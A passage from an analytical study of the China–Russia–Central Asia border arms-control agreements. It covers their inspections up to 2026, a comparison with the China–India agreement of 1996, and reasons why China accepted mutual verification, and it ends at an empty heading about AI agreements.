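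The CFE Treaty has an article on national technical means of verification, such as satellites. None of the 1997 agreement's sixteen articles covers them, but the agreement does not prohibit their use. Russia and China can each check the other's declarations against its own satellite images. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan presumably depend on what Russia shows them.

Intelligence matters even more just outside the zone, where inspectors have no rights. If an army gathered tanks there, satellites would be the most likely source of warning.

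## The agreements in practice, 1998 to 2026

Each agreement could take effect only after all five states had completed their domestic procedures. The day after the presidents signed the 1997 agreement in Moscow, the Jamestown Foundation noted that their states still had to ratify it.

Published totals give a rough date for the start of inspections. The two sides had carried out more than 140 inspections and held more than 30 meetings by November 2017, according to Xinhua's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017). The agreement allowed 12 inspections a year during the 24 months of reductions and eight a year afterwards. At those maximum rates, 140 inspections would have taken about 16 and a half years, so they must have begun by the middle of 2001 unless the sides agreed on extra ones. The agreement was in force by then, so its two-year deadline for the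 reductions expired in 2003 at the latest.

Russia planned to make its cuts as part of a general reform of its armed forces, according to FAS. This makes the agreement's effect hard to isolate, because Russia might have cut some of the units that left the border zone even without it. Xinhua reported that the troops and weapons in the zone were below the limits by 2017, but did not say when each side met the limits.

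The five presidents kept meeting, and in June 2001 they and the president of Uzbekistan founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). *China in Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan* (Ismail, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, describes the 1996 agreement as the SCO's foundation. The SCO concentrated on terrorism and separatism, with its own anti-terrorism body and yearly exercises. The two military agreements still applied only to the original five states.

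This separation probably helped them last. Uzbekistan has no border with China, and the SCO later admitted India and Pakistan, which have serious border disputes. The SCO also makes decisions by consensus of all its members, and Ismail gives this as a reason why China turned to smaller formats for its security aims in Central Asia. In the Joint Control Group, which oversees the border agreements, only two sides have to agree.

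### Renewal after 2020

The 1997 agreement had a first term of more than 23 years, to the end of 2020. Article 14, as far as one can tell from Zakonpravo.kz's translation, extends the agreement for another five years unless one side gives written notice beforehand. On that reading, it would have renewed at the end of 2020 and again at the end of 2025, and the present term would run until 31 December 2030. According to Our China Story, a Chinese spokesman said at the time of the signing that the parties could extend the agreement by mutual consent, which seems to imply that they would have to sign an extension.

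The governments did not have to act to extend the border agreement, but Russia and China needed a protocol to extend another agreement. In 2009 they had agreed to notify each other of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and that agreement was due to expire on 16 December 2020. The two defence ministers signed a protocol on 15 December, with the approval of both heads of state, extending it by ten years, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website.

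Automatic renewal makes an agreement durable because no parliament has to vote again and no government gets an obvious occasion to demand new ceilings. But an agreement can also survive this way when the parties have little interest in it. The inspections are better evidence of interest, because every year the parties have to train the teams, open the barracks and pay for the travel.

### The pandemic years

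The record is weakest for 2020 to 2022. China closed its land borders to most travellers early in the pandemic and did not fully reopen them until January 2023. An inspection brings a foreign team into a barracks for a day or more, so some interruption to inspections seems likely. The host may postpone an inspection because of events outside its control, which would presumably include a pandemic, so an interruption would not have been a breach.

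The numbering of the Joint Control Group's meetings does not show whether there was a gap. The group had held its 50th meeting by May 2026. At two meetings a year, it would have held 16 or 17 since November 2017, and 33 or 34 before then. That matches the "more than 30" Xinhua reported at the time. But the earlier total could also have been as high as 39, in which case the group has since missed five or six meetings, or about three years' worth. A new total for inspections would be better evidence. Without any gap, the two sides should have passed 210 inspections in 2026.

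### The statements and inspections of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Joint Control Group met in Cholpon-Ata, Kyrgyzstan. According to the Russian embassy's account in CentralasianLIGHT's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* (2025), all five states were fully implementing both agreements, troop levels were below the limits, and the year's inspections were going to plan.

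On 22 April 2026, four days before the 30th anniversary of the Shanghai signing, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, sent the group a congratulatory letter. He called the agreements a successful example of how countries can build trust and keep a border peaceful, and hoped the border areas would remain "fertile ground for intergenerational friendship". The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the letter, *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary* (2026), contains no figures on forces or inspections.

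Each of the year's four rounds normally consists of one inspection in each direction. The table combines PLA Daily reports with *中哈吉俄塔五國完成本年度邊境裁軍履約視察* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

| Round in 2026 | Border | Joint Party's inspection in China | China's inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 27 May to 4 June | Russian–Chinese, eastern part | Army patrol-boat unit | Air-defence missile brigade at Birobidzhan |
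| Second, from 9 June | Kazakh–Chinese | Regiment of the Xinjiang Military District | Kazakh border-guard branch near Chundzha, planned for 15 June |
| Third, in summer | Kyrgyz–Chinese | Unit not named | Unit not named |
| Fourth, ending in September | Russian–Chinese, eastern part | Military subdistrict of Jixi | Russia's 338th rocket artillery brigade |

The second round came five days after the first. Nine inspectors entered China at the Khorgos crossing on the morning of 9 June and drove to the regiment, where Chinese officers briefed them that afternoon on its authorised strength, its equipment and the layout of the barracks. The inspectors then looked through several storerooms (PLA Daily, *中哈吉俄塔开展新一轮边境裁军履约视察*, 2026). A lieutenant colonel from Kazakhstan's defence ministry led the team and signed the report, whereas a Russian had led the visit to the patrol-boat unit. The leader may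 therefore come from the country whose border the round covers.

In the fourth round, a Chinese team of nine first crossed into Russia at Suifenhe and inspected the 338th brigade. On 1 September, nine officers from the Joint Party entered China at the same crossing and went to Jixi, in Heilongjiang province, to inspect the subdistrict's offices, storerooms and barracks. Both visits ended with a favourable verdict, and Sputnik reported that the year's inspections were complete. The parties must next exchange data by 15 December.

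All the inspections of 2026 took place between late May and early September, and the last round of 2017 was in mid-August. If this is the usual pattern, inspectors never see the border in winter, when the rivers freeze and an army can cross them most easily. The figures in the yearly data exchange are for 1 January, so they are about five months old when inspectors first check them.

The two western rounds covered Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan and used up the western quota, so nobody inspected the Tajik–Chinese border or the short Russian stretch in the Altai that year. The two sides could inspect every stretch within two years if they rotated the locations, but the public reports do not show whether they do.

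Of the six named units, only the 338th brigade clearly has large numbers of the weapons that the ceilings limit, since rocket launchers of 122 mm or more count as artillery. A military subdistrict is a local headquarters that deals largely with recruitment, militia and border defence, so it is unlikely to have surplus tanks. The Joint Party may have chosen units like these because it had little else to choose from in China. China declared no tanks in the eastern strip in 1997 and promised not to build up its forces there. If it has kept that promise, most of its sites there are probably border posts, boat units and small garrisons.

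### Russian units leave for Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has changed the military situation on the eastern border more than anything else since 1997. In early 2022 Russia sent a large part of the combat forces of its Eastern Military District to Belarus, and they joined the attack on Kyiv. They included the 64th motor rifle brigade, which is based near Khabarovsk, inside the 100-kilometre zone. Russia later also took old tanks out of storage in the Far East.

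Neither agreement prevented brigades from leaving the border zone for another front. China need not be told when a brigade leaves, because the duty to give notice covers only troops entering the zone. China should then learn of the change at the next meeting of the Joint Control Group or from the next yearly figures.

Those figures are much more sensitive in wartime. If Russia reports the soldiers and tanks actually present, it tells China every December how far the war has depleted its forces in the Far East. The ambiguous wording may allow Russia to report authorised strength for soldiers instead, which would let an absent brigade appear complete. Sputnik's report on the 338th brigade uses a Chinese term that normally means authorised strength, which suggests Russia may do this, but the term may just be a stock phrase.

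Even under that method, inspectors would notice half-empty barracks. Russia nevertheless let Chinese officers into units near the border in the fifth year of the war. Russia may trust China not to pass on what the officers saw, or assume that Chinese satellites had already shown most of it.

The claim that Russian troops are below the limit is therefore plausible. It was also the official position in 2017, well before the invasion. The ceiling of 119,400 troops in the eastern part does not restrict Russia while it needs its soldiers elsewhere. It could matter again if the war ends and Russia, which has enlarged its army, brings back more units than it took away.

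For now, the limit on China may be the more useful one for Russia. In the 1980s China had more to fear from a surprise attack, but with many Russian units in Ukraine, a Chinese build-up would worry Russia more than a Russian build-up would worry China. Russia's protection then depends less on the equal ceilings than on China's apparent promise in the confidential memorandum not to add forces in the east.

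When Russia moved troops west, the agreements gave it some assurance about the first 100 km beyond the border and a way to ask questions. Its political partnership with Beijing surely did more to make the move safer, because China's main forces lie outside the zone and no ceiling prevents them from approaching it.

### Exercises become joint

Russia claimed that nearly 300,000 troops took part in its Vostok 2018 exercise in September 2018. Outside analysts doubted the claimed number, which was more than seven times the 40,000 troops that the 1996 agreement allows in one exercise in the eastern part of the zone.

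The headline figure did not imply a breach, because the ban applies only within 100 km of the border and Vostok covered ranges and seas across a large part of Russia. Its main ground exercise was at Tsugol, about 150 km from the nearest Chinese territory. Vostok shows that the exercise rules do little to restrain a large army that plans around them.

The Vostok 2018 exercise shows why the rules have become less important. China sent about 3,200 soldiers to it, while the 1996 agreement provides for at most six observers at an exercise. China also did not need ten days' written notice of an exercise in which its own soldiers were taking part. The five states had already held several "Peace Mission" exercises together within the SCO, and their border forces ran regular joint patrols, according to Xinhua.

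But joint exercises cannot fully replace the rules, because Russia could stop inviting China if relations cooled. The limit of 40,000 and the duty to announce large exercises would still be in force.

### New structures and new weapons

From late 2015, China replaced its seven military regions with five theatre commands, cut 300,000 personnel and turned most of its army divisions into brigades. The ceilings could stay the same because they apply to the number of soldiers and weapons, whatever their unit. But the yearly declarations list each unit and its superior command, so Chinese officers must have had to redo much of their list. The agreements seem to have kept working after the change. PLA Daily reported that the patrol-boat unit inspected in 2026 belonged to the new Northern Theatre Command.

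New weapons are harder to classify because the categories date from 1997 and have no entry for drones. Zakonpravo.kz's translation defines a combat aircraft by its weapons and intended targets, and does not mention a pilot. A large armed drone might therefore count as a combat aircraft, but the small drones that both sides use in the war in Ukraine almost certainly would not.

Whether armed drones count as combat aircraft matters in the west, where the ceiling for combat aircraft is zero. Ismail notes that China has supplied Central Asia with CH-4, CH-5 and Wing Loong drones, which can carry missiles. If they do count, a Central Asian army that stationed even one within 100 km of China would put the whole Joint Party over its limit. The Joint Control Group can discuss such questions of interpretation, but its conclusions are confidential.

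Modern rocket artillery also reduces the value of a 100-kilometre strip, because it can reach the border from beyond the edge of the zone.

### Chinese facilities in Tajikistan

The negotiators of the 1990s hardly foresaw that Chinese personnel might be stationed on the Tajik side of the border. In 2016 China, Tajikistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan set up a joint security mechanism, and China has since funded and equipped several facilities in Tajikistan. The best known is near the village of Shaimak in the Pamirs, inside the agreements' border zone. Officially it is a base for Tajik rapid-reaction forces. According to Ismail, Western media and some foreign experts describe Chinese personnel there, but the Chinese and Tajik governments deny that it is a foreign military base.

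More facilities have followed. In 2021 the Tajik parliament ratified an agreement on a base for interior ministry forces in the Ishkashim district, costing about 55 million yuan (8.5 million dollars). On 4 March 2026 it ratified another, under which China will build nine border facilities with a grant of 424 million yuan. These are on the Afghan border, most of which is far from China and outside the zone.

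A small Chinese contingent at Shaimak would not threaten the numerical limits for the western part, but it is hard to classify. The agreements assume that Chinese forces are in China and the Joint Party's forces are on the other side of the line. They also have no category for paramilitary police. If the Chinese at Shaimak are paramilitary police, they may not count toward the limits, and the much larger police forces that China keeps in Xinjiang may not either.

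The facilities are not evidence that China has broken either agreement, since Tajikistan invited the help and its government says its own forces are in charge. But the facilities show that the agreements' limits do little to curb the kind of influence that concerns Ismail, who expects a quiet competition between Russia and China in Central Asia. China gains that influence through grants, surveillance systems, weapons and officer training, which inspections of barracks would not reveal.

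### How far to trust the record

Almost everything the public knows about compliance comes from the five governments, and there are fewer independent accounts than news reports. For the September 2026 round, Sputnik relied on PLA Daily. Tajikistan's Avesta (2026) cited China's defence ministry, although Tajik officers were part of the Joint Party. CentralasianLIGHT took the statement that forces were below the limits in 2025 from another news site, which had taken it from the Russian embassy. In June 2026 the leader of a Chinese inspection team described the agreements to PLA Daily in almost the same words as Wang Yi's letter.

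None of the five governments appears to have publicly accused another of a breach. This is only limited evidence of compliance, because a few small violations would probably not have become public. Under the secrecy rule, a government that publicised a suspicious count would itself break the agreement, and friendly governments would also have political reasons to settle the matter in private.

A refusal to admit inspectors would be harder to hide, because the visits follow a yearly schedule and military newspapers report on them.

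### A working system or a ritual?

The system is arguably a ritual, because it seems to forbid very little that anyone now wants to do. Russia needs its troops in Ukraine, and China's main military concerns are elsewhere. Inspection teams visit headquarters and boat units in the warm months, hear a briefing, sign a favourable report and tour a border city. Good relations may explain both the calm border and the inspections, in which case the agreements would have contributed little to the calm.

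Supporters can reply that this record is consistent with a working arms control system. The limits on troops near the border make a surprise attack harder to prepare, and inspections should be uneventful if nobody is preparing one. The agreements have also outlasted great changes in the balance of power. Russia was the stronger party on this border when the talks began and now has more to fear, yet neither side has used its right to leave.

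The system probably matters most to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which are far weaker than China and have fewer means of watching its army. The agreements let their officers into Chinese garrisons in Xinjiang and limit China to 11,000 regular troops and 90 tanks along their whole shared border and the Russian Altai. That is a tight limit for such a large army, and it may be the only ceiling that still affects where China puts its forces.

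For Russia and China, the inspections are more of a precaution. Both keep lists of trained inspectors, and China's defence ministry has an office for the two agreements, whose head Xinhua quoted in 2017. If relations deteriorated, the two armies would already have current figures, working contacts and a right to ask for access, which took their predecessors more than seven years to negotiate. But the inspections became routine while the two governments were friendly, and there is no public sign that either side has ever had to demand an inspection of a place the other wanted to hide.

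## Why China accepted mutual verification on this border

The Chinese government has not published the discussions that led it to admit foreign officers to its garrisons, so outside scholars have inferred its motives from the timing of the agreements, official speeches and the terms themselves. Most of them asked slightly different questions, such as why China sought quiet borders or why it gave up land. China could have done either without inspections. It could have settled for a promise of non-aggression, or for limits on forces that each side checked with its own intelligence, so an explanation of the 1997 agreement also has to cover why China accepted inspectors.

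### Parity with Russia and protection against it

Robert Bedeski's *Approaches to Transparency in Arms Control and Verification* (2000–01), a study funded by the Canadian foreign ministry, describes the prevalent view in China that transparency works only between states of equal power, because a weaker state loses by revealing its weakness. Bedeski saw China's agreements with the former Soviet states and with India as a sign that rough military parity allows limited transparency and verification.

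The timing partly supports him. In the 1980s an inspection would have shown Soviet officers how old China's tanks and aircraft were. By 1997 the Russian army was smaller and short of money, and China had less to fear from Russian inspections. But China entered the talks in 1989, when the Soviet army was still much stronger, and monitoring was not among the three disagreements that Soviet officials recorded in February 1990.

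Parity existed only between the Russian and Chinese armies as a whole. Russia had thousands more nuclear warheads than China. It also had tanks in the eastern part of the zone, where China declared none. The three Central Asian states could not match China in anything. The parity argument is more convincing in a narrower form: neither Russia nor China could hope to win a war by exploiting what its inspectors learned, and equal ceilings left neither at the other's mercy.

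China also stood to gain from limits on a neighbour that had threatened it for two decades. Without a treaty, Gorbachev's successors could have reversed his unilateral cuts. The ceilings also seem to have required more of the former Soviet states than of China. RFE/RL (1997) reported an expected 15 per cent cut for all four of those states but gave no figure for China.

This motive explains the inspections better than parity does, because a government that fears its neighbour's return wants to count that neighbour's tanks. China had few other ways to count them. Its reconnaissance satellites of the mid-1990s stayed in orbit for about two weeks and sent their film back in a capsule, so they could not monitor a garrison all year. Russia had better satellites and presumably needed the inspections less.

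By 1997 Russia was not much of a threat to China and was selling it fighter aircraft and submarines. At most, China was guarding against a Russian recovery, and it would hardly have made large concessions for that.

### What the inspections cost China

China gave up little by accepting verification. It gave its military figures only to the Joint Party (Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan), which had to keep them secret, and the agreement did not cover China's strategic missiles or most of its main army units.

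Bedeski treats information as a commodity that governments sell to each other. An authoritarian government demands a lot in return for its first disclosure, since this may set a precedent for openness at home. What it demands for the next disclosure depends on what the other government did with the last one, for example whether it used the information to discover further secrets without giving anything in return. On this border, the secrecy rule reduced the risk by keeping the figures from the Chinese public, Japan and the United States.

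Sha Zukang, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, defended a similar position at the United Nations in November 1997, seven months after the Moscow signing. He said that no country could be completely open about its forces and that the same degree of openness would help some countries and endanger others. He concluded that any universal standard would fail and that workable measures could come only from specific treaties negotiated to suit their parties. Kenneth Allen summarises the speech in *Investigating Confidence-Building Measures in the Asia–Pacific Region*, a Stimson Center collection edited by Singh (1999).

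The inspections were a burden for China, which had to list its units with their coordinates, open barracks and train inspectors, and had few experts to organise this. Sha told Allen in January 1999 that his department had fewer than 30 staff, most very young and with little practical experience. Russia had already used the European rules, and borrowing them must have saved the Chinese negotiators a lot of drafting.

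A low cost explains why China did not refuse inspections, but it is not a reason to want them.

### Quiet borders, Taiwan and the economy

Allen argues that China used confidence-building measures mainly to secure a stable region in which its economy could grow, which would keep the country politically stable. He dates the change to the opening of the economy in the early 1980s and to 1985, when the Communist Party's Central Military Commission told the armed forces to stop preparing for an "early, major, and nuclear war" and to prepare for limited wars around China's borders and seas. An army with that task has less reason to keep its best divisions opposite Russia.

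According to Allen, the border measures let China withdraw some forces and helped it cut its armed forces by more than a million from 1985. The second claim is doubtful because China made most of that cut by 1987, before the talks on border forces began. The timing of the measures better fits the further cut of 500,000 people that Jiang announced in September 1997, five months after signing the treaty in Moscow.

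Tension over Taiwan gave China a more urgent reason to want a quiet northern border. Before the island's presidential election in March 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near the island, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. The five presidents met in Shanghai a month later. But the border talks had begun more than six years earlier, so the crisis could have affected only their final stage.

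Better relations with Moscow also gave China access to weapons and technology, which the West had largely refused to sell it since the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. But Russia delivered the first modern fighters to China in 1992, several years before any inspection, so China evidently did not have to admit inspectors to get them.

These reasons explain why China wanted good relations with its neighbours, but not why it accepted mutual verification, since many countries have good relations without letting each other's officers into their barracks.

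### Unrest in Xinjiang

M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that China offered territorial compromises mostly when its leaders felt threatened at home, as they did after the Tibetan revolt of 1959, the failure of the Great Leap Forward, the Tiananmen protests, and the violence in Xinjiang in the 1990s. His *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) examined 23 territorial disputes that China had been involved in since 1949. China had offered compromises in 17 of them and usually received less than half of the contested land.

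Fravel argues that a government can usually maintain a territorial claim for years with little difficulty, while a concession may anger its own public and a war may go badly. A rebellion near the border makes delay riskier, because the neighbour can either arm and shelter the rebels or close the border and hand them over. The government may then value the neighbour's goodwill more than the land.

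There is good evidence that China gave up territorial claims in Central Asia in return for help against separatists. The Soviet collapse left China with weak new neighbours, and it could have pressed its claims, but it gave up most of the disputed land. In a leaked 1996 document, the Central Committee instructed the government to "urge these countries to limit and weaken the activities of separatist forces" on their territory. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China and closed newspapers, and Kyrgyzstan's President Akayev promised that nobody would use Kyrgyz soil against China.

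Fravel also considered whether China was seeking partners against the United States, but rejected this explanation for Central Asia because China signed many of the boundary agreements before American interest in Caspian oil grew in the mid-1990s. Wolf and Fravel later exchanged views on structural causes, meaning the distribution of power between states, in *Correspondence* (2006).

Fravel's argument was meant to explain concessions of land, and it explains inspections less well. Most of the troops allowed under the 1997 ceilings are in the eastern part of the zone, far from Xinjiang, and the talks on forces began before the violence in Xinjiang. Inspecting a Kazakh regiment also does not catch separatists, and although cooperation between border troops may, it does not require troop ceilings.

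The Tiananmen crisis fits the timing better. It left China isolated and under sanctions, and Fravel shows that Beijing afterwards dropped its demand that Moscow settle the eastern and western boundaries together. The talks on border forces opened five months after the crackdown. But the leaders had already agreed to reduce those forces at their May summit, shortly before the crackdown. The crisis probably made China keener on an agreement it already wanted.

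### An arrangement among neighbours

China presented the agreements as a matter between neighbours and as a model for a different kind of security. Its first defence white paper, published in July 1998, linked its recent border agreements to a new security concept. Allen lists the principles: states take part as equals, decide unanimously after consultation, look for common ground while setting differences aside, and proceed step by step. The white paper also described enlarging military blocs and strengthening alliances as sources of instability. The US Department of Defense held that American alliances had made Asia more stable.

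The Russian–Chinese declaration of April 1997 called for a multipolar world, one with several centres of power, and for a new concept of security without bloc politics. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that Jiang told Yeltsin their partnership would help establish a "just and equitable new international order". At their 1999 summit, the five states repeated that their cooperation was not directed against other countries.

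This regional framing probably made the European rules easier for China to accept. The rules came from the CSCE, which China had condemned in the decade after 1975 as Western appeasement of the Soviet Union. In an agreement with its neighbours, China could use the rules without joining a European institution or conceding that the United States could demand similar access. The division into two parties also suited China, which preferred bilateral measures.

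But the negotiations began before the concept emerged in the mid-1990s, so the concept looks more like a description of what China had already agreed to than a reason for agreeing. Its principles are also general enough to fit an agreement without inspections equally well, and China signed such an agreement that same year.

### The agreement with India

India and China fought a war in 1962 and have never agreed on their boundary. A line of actual control separates the territory each holds. In September 1993 the two countries signed an agreement to keep the peace along it, and agreed in principle to reduce their forces, announce exercises and restrict flights. On 29 November 1996, during Jiang Zemin's visit to New Delhi, the foreign ministers signed a second agreement that was supposed to turn these principles into rules.

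The comparison is useful because China had the same leaders and was dealing with the same subject seven months after the Shanghai summit. The table draws on the treaty text in Rediff's *The Historic Treaty* and on the *Fact-Sheet on Agreements Signed* (1997), a summary in an Indian journal.

| Subject | Agreements of the five states | India–China agreement of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting line | Boundary, mostly settled | Line of actual control, partly undefined |
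| Zone | 100 km on each side | To be agreed |
| Ceilings | Fixed in 1997 | Promised, without numbers |
| Data exchange | Every year | Promised, without a date |
| Largest exercise | 40,000 participants in the east, 4,000 in the west | The sides "avoid" more than one division, about 15,000 troops, close to the line |
| Compulsory notice of an exercise | More than 25,000 participants, in the east | More than one brigade group, about 5,000 troops |
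| Combat aircraft | Ceiling on their number in the zone | No flights within 10 km of the line without prior notice |
| Doubts about compliance | Answer due within seven days, then further steps | Questions and answers through diplomats, with no deadline |
| Inspections | Eight a year | None |

In Article I of their agreement, India and China promise not to attack each other with their border forces, in much the same terms as the Shanghai agreement. Article VI forbids either side to open fire or set off explosives within 2 km of the line, except at small-arms ranges. It also requires soldiers who meet face to face to exercise restraint while their governments consult.

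China insisted on weaker rules in some respects but accepted a stricter one for announcing exercises. The duty to announce starts at a fifth of the threshold that applies on the eastern Russian border, although the agreement does not define how close to the border an exercise must be for the duty to apply.

The ceilings in Article III would have covered soldiers, border forces and paramilitary forces, as well as tanks, infantry combat vehicles, guns, mortars and missiles. The list of missiles is broader than in the agreements with Russia and Central Asia, as it includes anti-aircraft missiles and surface-to-surface missiles of any range. The agreement left everything needed to put Article III into effect, including the depth of the zones, for later talks.

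### Why the undefined line blocked the numbers

Negotiators need to know where a zone begins before they can count the troops in it. Suppose 100 Indian soldiers hold a ridge that India places 2 km inside its own territory and China places 1 km inside Chinese territory. India would count them towards its ceiling, but China would consider them intruders and accept none there. China would seem to accept India's presence if it sent inspectors to the post under a treaty, and India would seem to give up its claim if it left the post off its list to avoid an argument.

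Under Article X, some provisions can take full effect only when the two sides share an understanding of where the line runs, and both must exchange maps of the whole line "as soon as possible". This gave each government a reason to draw the line in its own favor, because any valley missing from its map would be hard to claim later.

States can agree to limit forces along a border they still dispute. The 1997 agreement covered the Tajik border even though China still claimed about 28,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains in Tajikistan when the five presidents signed it. That was over a fifth of the size of the area in dispute between China and India, which Fravel puts at 125,000 square kilometres. The agreement could probably cover the Tajik border because China's claim there existed mainly on maps and each side knew where the other's troops were. By contrast, Indian and Chinese troops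 disagree about who now controls some places, and both send patrols there. The Tajik border was also a minor part of an agreement that mainly concerned Russia.

Terrain caused further difficulty. Chinese troops can drive across the Tibetan plateau to much of the line, while Indian troops have to climb to it from the plains. Equal ceilings would favour the army that could bring up reinforcements faster. Under Article III, the negotiators must therefore consider the terrain, the roads and the time needed to move troops in and out. This is fair, but it rules out equal ceilings, the simplest formula.

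### From the map exchange to the Galwan clash

India and China exchanged maps of the short middle section of the line in 2000. They tried to do the same for the western section in 2002, but their maps differed so much that the exchange failed. They never agreed on zones or ceilings.

China and India instead added rules of conduct. A 2005 protocol set out what patrols should do when they meet, and a 2013 agreement created more channels between the two armies. Fravel (2015) observes in *Things Fall Apart* that China improved relations with some neighbours by settling territorial disputes and with others by playing them down. With India it played the dispute down, which worked as long as neither army tried to change the situation on the ground.

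In the spring of 2020 the Chinese and Indian armies moved large forces to the western section of their border. On 15 June their soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. These were the first deaths in fighting on that border in 45 years. The soldiers did not use firearms, so the rule against opening fire near the line probably still had some effect.

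India accused China of breaking the 1993 and 1996 agreements by massing troops, and China accused Indian soldiers of crossing the line. India could not name a limit that China had exceeded because no troop ceiling had been set, and neither side could prove who had crossed the line because they had not agreed where it ran. Inspections might not have prevented the clash, since the armies were fighting over the line's location, but inspectors could have asked about the extra units before June.

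The Chinese and Indian armies withdrew from Galwan within weeks and from several other places in 2021 and 2022, partly by creating buffer zones that neither side patrols. In October 2024 the governments reached an arrangement for the last two places, Depsang and Demchok. This separated the soldiers who had been facing each other, but the reinforcements behind them stayed.

In August 2025 India and China agreed to set up a group of experts on demarcating the boundary in areas "where conditions are ripe", according to Xinhua's *10-point consensus reached during China-India boundary meeting* (2025). They also planned to extend the talks between generals to the eastern and central sections, and to agree on principles and methods before reducing tensions further. None of the ten points mentions ceilings, data exchange or inspections. Almost 29 years after promising to limit their forces, the two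 countries were about as far along as Soviet and Chinese negotiators had been in 1990.

### Which explanations survive the comparison

An explanation that applies equally to both borders cannot account for the inspectors on one of them.

| Explanation | Russia and Central Asia | India |
|---|---|---|
| Rough parity | Yes, because of Russia | Yes, according to Bedeski, but terrain makes equal ceilings unequal |
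| Limiting a neighbour that had been stronger | Yes | Hardly: China won the war of 1962 |
| Low cost | Yes | Uncertain, since the missile list was broad and the zones undefined |
| Quiet borders for the economy and Taiwan | Yes | Yes |
| Insecurity at home | Yes | Yes |
| Regional framing | Yes | Yes |

The wish for quiet borders, insecurity at home and regional framing may all help to explain why China signed an agreement with each neighbour. Fravel argues that the measures with India gave China "breathing space" to deal with its internal problems. But those measures did not include inspections, so the need for breathing space does not by itself explain why China accepted inspections on this border.

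Rough parity can only partly explain why China accepted mutual verification, if Bedeski is right that it also existed with India. He thought the agreement with Russia was easier because Communist institutions had shaped both Russia and China but not India. That may have helped, since the two armies had similar structures and many weapons of the same origin. But a shared Communist background was not enough either. Vietnam is also a Communist state and settled its land border with China in 1999, yet the two have announced no comparable system of inspections. This also suggests that settling a border does not by itself lead to inspections.

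The two strongest explanations are that China gained more from checking Russia's forces than from checking India's, and that it had a workable line from which to measure. Inspections were then acceptable because they imposed little burden. These explanations together also fit the timing, since the inspections came with the force ceilings.

### China's doctrine on transparency

China's stated policy on nuclear transparency seems at odds with accepting mutual verification. The State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, says each state should carry out nuclear transparency voluntarily and in line with its own conditions. It describes openness about "intentions and policies" as the most useful kind in the present situation, and China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical transparency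 measure.

The border agreements rest on nearly the opposite principle from China's nuclear doctrine. Under that doctrine, China would only have to tell Russia that its intentions on the border were peaceful. The agreements include a promise about intentions, but they also require data exchanges and inspections, which concern capabilities.

Beijing can accept verification of its conventional forces on this border and keep its nuclear forces secret with little inconsistency, because openness carries different risks for different weapons. An enemy that knows where all 300 of a country's nuclear missiles are might hope to destroy them in a surprise attack. If it cannot tell whether there are 300 or 400, it has to expect retaliation from the ones it missed. A Russian officer who learns that a Chinese regiment has 30 howitzers gains no such advantage.

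Chinese officials also apply the argument about unequal power to the United States. Allen found that they see American openness as a way to advertise strength and deter others, and believe that openness would only expose China's weakness. Bedeski likens Western demands, as they see them, to a man with a pistol telling a man with a knife to throw the knife away. China's nuclear forces have grown a great deal since then, which should make secrecy less important if weakness is the only reason for it. The white paper says that all nuclear powers should join disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe", but only after the countries with the largest arsenals have made deep cuts.

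China objects only to some forms of verification. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* contrasts a broad Western idea of transparency, as a standard for judging states, with a narrower United Nations definition, as information that states provide systematically under formal or informal agreements. It finds that China has made significant efforts to accommodate the narrower definition. The border agreements and Sha's 1997 argument both fit that definition well.

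The white paper reports that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. It also supports a verifiable ban on producing fissile material for weapons and a binding verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

The parity explanation does not easily account for China's acceptance of chemical weapons inspections by an international organisation whose members include the United States. According to Allen, China was uneasy about the convention's transparency rules but thought that staying outside would do it more diplomatic harm. However, chemical inspectors check that banned weapons are absent, so a country that complies reveals little about its military strength, whereas border inspectors count weapons that the host is allowed to keep and might one day use.

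China has not opened its nuclear forces even to Russia, although the two countries have visited each other's garrisons for nearly three decades. The white paper cites their agreement to notify each other of missile launches as a confidence-building measure, but that agreement does not require them to list their missiles or allow inspections.

### Necessary and helpful conditions

An agreement of this kind seems to require a line that both armies can work with, so that each side knows which troops belong to whom. China's 1996 agreement with India is strong evidence for this, because it names the lack of such a line as an obstacle. The line did not have to be a final boundary, as the Pamirs show.

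The exclusion of nuclear forces looks equally necessary. China has let no outsiders inspect these forces, and it would very likely have rejected the 1997 agreement if inspectors could have visited its missile brigades.

China also seems to have needed to gain something from checking the other side, and to have needed limits that did not leave it at a disadvantage. The evidence for these two conditions is weaker. They fit the Russian case well, but nobody knows how much China had to gain or how unequal a balance of forces it would have accepted.

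Confidentiality may also have made verification easier for China to accept. China left the UN's public register of arms transfers in November 1998 because the United States used it to report sales to Taiwan, though China has since resumed reporting. A private exchange of information with neighbours is less exposed to such disputes. It remains untested whether China would accept the same border inspections if the results were published.

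The economy, the Taiwan crisis, the unrest in Xinjiang, Russian weapons sales, the ready-made European rules and China's wish to present an alternative to American alliances all made an agreement more attractive. Without any one of them, the agreements might have come later or contained less, but none appears to have been indispensable.

Two cases cannot prove any of this. The borders differ in terrain, history of fighting and the experience of the states on the other side. Russia had been receiving foreign inspectors in Europe for years, while India had no comparable experience. The agreements were also not independent, since the same Chinese leadership approved both within months of each other. And the Indian text does not show which side was unwilling to accept inspections. If it was India, the comparison reveals less about China's motives than it seems to.

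China's reasons may also have changed since 1997, when it wanted protection against a Russian recovery. As of 2026 it has the stronger army on this border, and it may keep admitting inspectors mainly because the visits impose little burden and stopping them would alarm a partner.

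## What an AI agreement would need to reproduce

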